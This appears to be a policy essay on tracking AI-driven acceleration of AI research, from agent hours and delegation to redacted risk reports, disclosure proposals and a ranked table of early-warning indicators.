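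These measures therefore indicate different stages. Speed could double while people remain essential, and their time may eventually limit further speed-up. If agents began to match human inventions in tests like Epoch AI's, that limit would be much weaker. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so it would be risky to assume that the need for human ideas will keep limiting the speed-up.

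### From assistance to delegation

As agents do more work alone, the share of working hours that people spend with AI becomes a poorer measure of AI use, and the hours that agents run may be a better one. Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. OpenAI reports that by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent may achieve much more or much less in an hour than a person does, but the ratio shows a change that a survey of employees' hours would miss.

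A worker who uses AI as an assistant stays involved throughout a task, while one who delegates hands over the whole task and collects the result. The difference matters because people have limited time to supervise. One person can supervise six agents that each need ten minutes of help every hour, or 48 that each need ten minutes every eight hours. Output could therefore rise quickly even if the number of users stayed the same.

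Delegation was still incomplete even at OpenAI, where, in the six months to July, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. AI companies can see how often users step in, but few outsiders can measure this. Survey respondents may not remember how often they intervened, and may count a task as delegated after rewriting half of the AI's work.

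AI companies spend far more on agents than other firms do. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, or about $50,000 over a month of 21 working days. The median Ramp customer spent $16.32 per employee in October. OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, and agents are unusually well suited to research, but a roughly 3,000-fold gap suggests that ordinary firms could use far more AI. If their spending per employee began to grow as fast as OpenAI's, the increase would probably be visible long before any effect on national productivity.

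The computing power that companies use to run models, rather than train them, should also rise early. It is hard to observe because the same chips can do both jobs, and a total can hide large changes in how they are used. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and its data show that the chips allocated to Astra-class training fell by 59.2 per cent in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall, so someone who watched only the total, or a data centre's electricity meter, would hardly have noticed.

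Hiring should move before employment. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, and 20,000 leave and are replaced each year. If firms halve their hiring, job starts drop by 50 per cent immediately, but employment falls by only 2.5 per cent after three months. As with the payroll data on young Americans, higher interest rates or earlier over-hiring could also explain a fall in hiring, so records of which employers use AI would help show whether AI was the cause.

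### What can outsiders see?

The most informative evidence about AI research is the least public. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, because a paper on which research methods work best would help Anthropic's competitors and might speed up AI progress generally. But the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement on the question that matters most. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and other work.

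Internal models create a further delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump and no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. The same delay removes more warning time as research speeds up. If outsiders see results three months late and progress has doubled in speed, they are behind by what would have been six months of progress at the old rate.

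Anthropic's August risk report shows how public and private estimates can differ. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

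METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic said in its stock-market listing filing that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If METR's suspicion is right, the public announcement came nearly four months late, which would be a recognition lag inside the company that had the best data, though a much shorter one than the lag for productivity figures.

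### Proposals for disclosure

OpenAI argues that AI companies, including itself, should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI with little human help. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown. OpenAI already publishes some of this data, but a company that reports voluntarily can leave out any measure that becomes embarrassing.

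Companies would also have to measure the same things. Epoch AI has drafted a list of more than 60 tasks in AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, modelled on the American government's O*NET database of occupations. It rated how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. OpenAI has used the list to classify what its agents do. If every large developer reported on the same list, readers could see a rise in the automation of planning or design even if the overall average barely changed.

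METR has asked Anthropic for larger and better-designed staff surveys, and for other evidence that would show changes earlier. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should see METR's full assessment, and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. Confidential disclosure to a government would address much of the company's objection, because competitors would not see the data. Disclosure would work only if the officials receiving the data understood it and had the authority to act.

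Statistical agencies could improve their figures without access to company secrets. They could ask workers about particular tasks, as Bick and colleagues do, and whether AI completed each task alone or only helped. They could ask firms how many hours their AI agents ran, and collect data from the few companies that sell most computing power. They should also avoid renaming AI in the middle of a series, which the Census Bureau did with "Super Intelligence".

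The thresholds in this table are proposals, except the one from Anthropic's policy. The indicators appear in the order they would most likely move, but neighbouring ones could easily swap places.

| Order | Indicator | Main cause of false alarms | Who can see it | Threshold that should change a careful observer's mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time horizon and Epoch Capabilities Index | Training on similar tasks, and noise near the top of the scale | Anyone, for released models | Progress at twice the earlier rate for a year, at two or more developers |
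| 2 | Research tasks that agents complete unaided | Researchers handing over easier tasks | AI companies | 80 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks, including design and planning |
| 3 | Speed of research inside AI companies | One unusually good model | AI companies and evaluators they invite | Twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much, plausibly because of AI (Anthropic's policy) |
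| 4 | Remote Labor Index | Projects that are simpler than whole jobs | Anyone, once developers publish scores | 80 per cent, at a lower total cost than hiring a professional |
| 5 | Invention of new research methods | Models that already know the answer | Evaluators with access and a large budget | Agents match recent human methods they have not seen in three separate tests |
| 6 | Agent hours per hour of human work | Agents left running to little effect | AI companies, and agencies if they ask | More than one in ordinary firms across several industries |
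| 7 | Tasks that workers delegate whole | Respondents who forget how much they corrected | AI companies, and survey researchers in part | Half of all tasks done with AI, in several industries |
| 8 | Computing power spent running models | Wasteful use, or chips moved from training | AI companies and cloud providers | Threefold growth in a year among customers outside the technology industry |
| 9 | Hiring in exposed jobs | Interest rates and earlier over-hiring | Payroll companies and statistical agencies | A 25 per cent fall relative to similar jobs for a year, mainly at firms that use AI heavily |
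| 10 | National productivity growth | Data-centre construction and ordinary noise | Everyone | 2 points above its old average for nine quarters |
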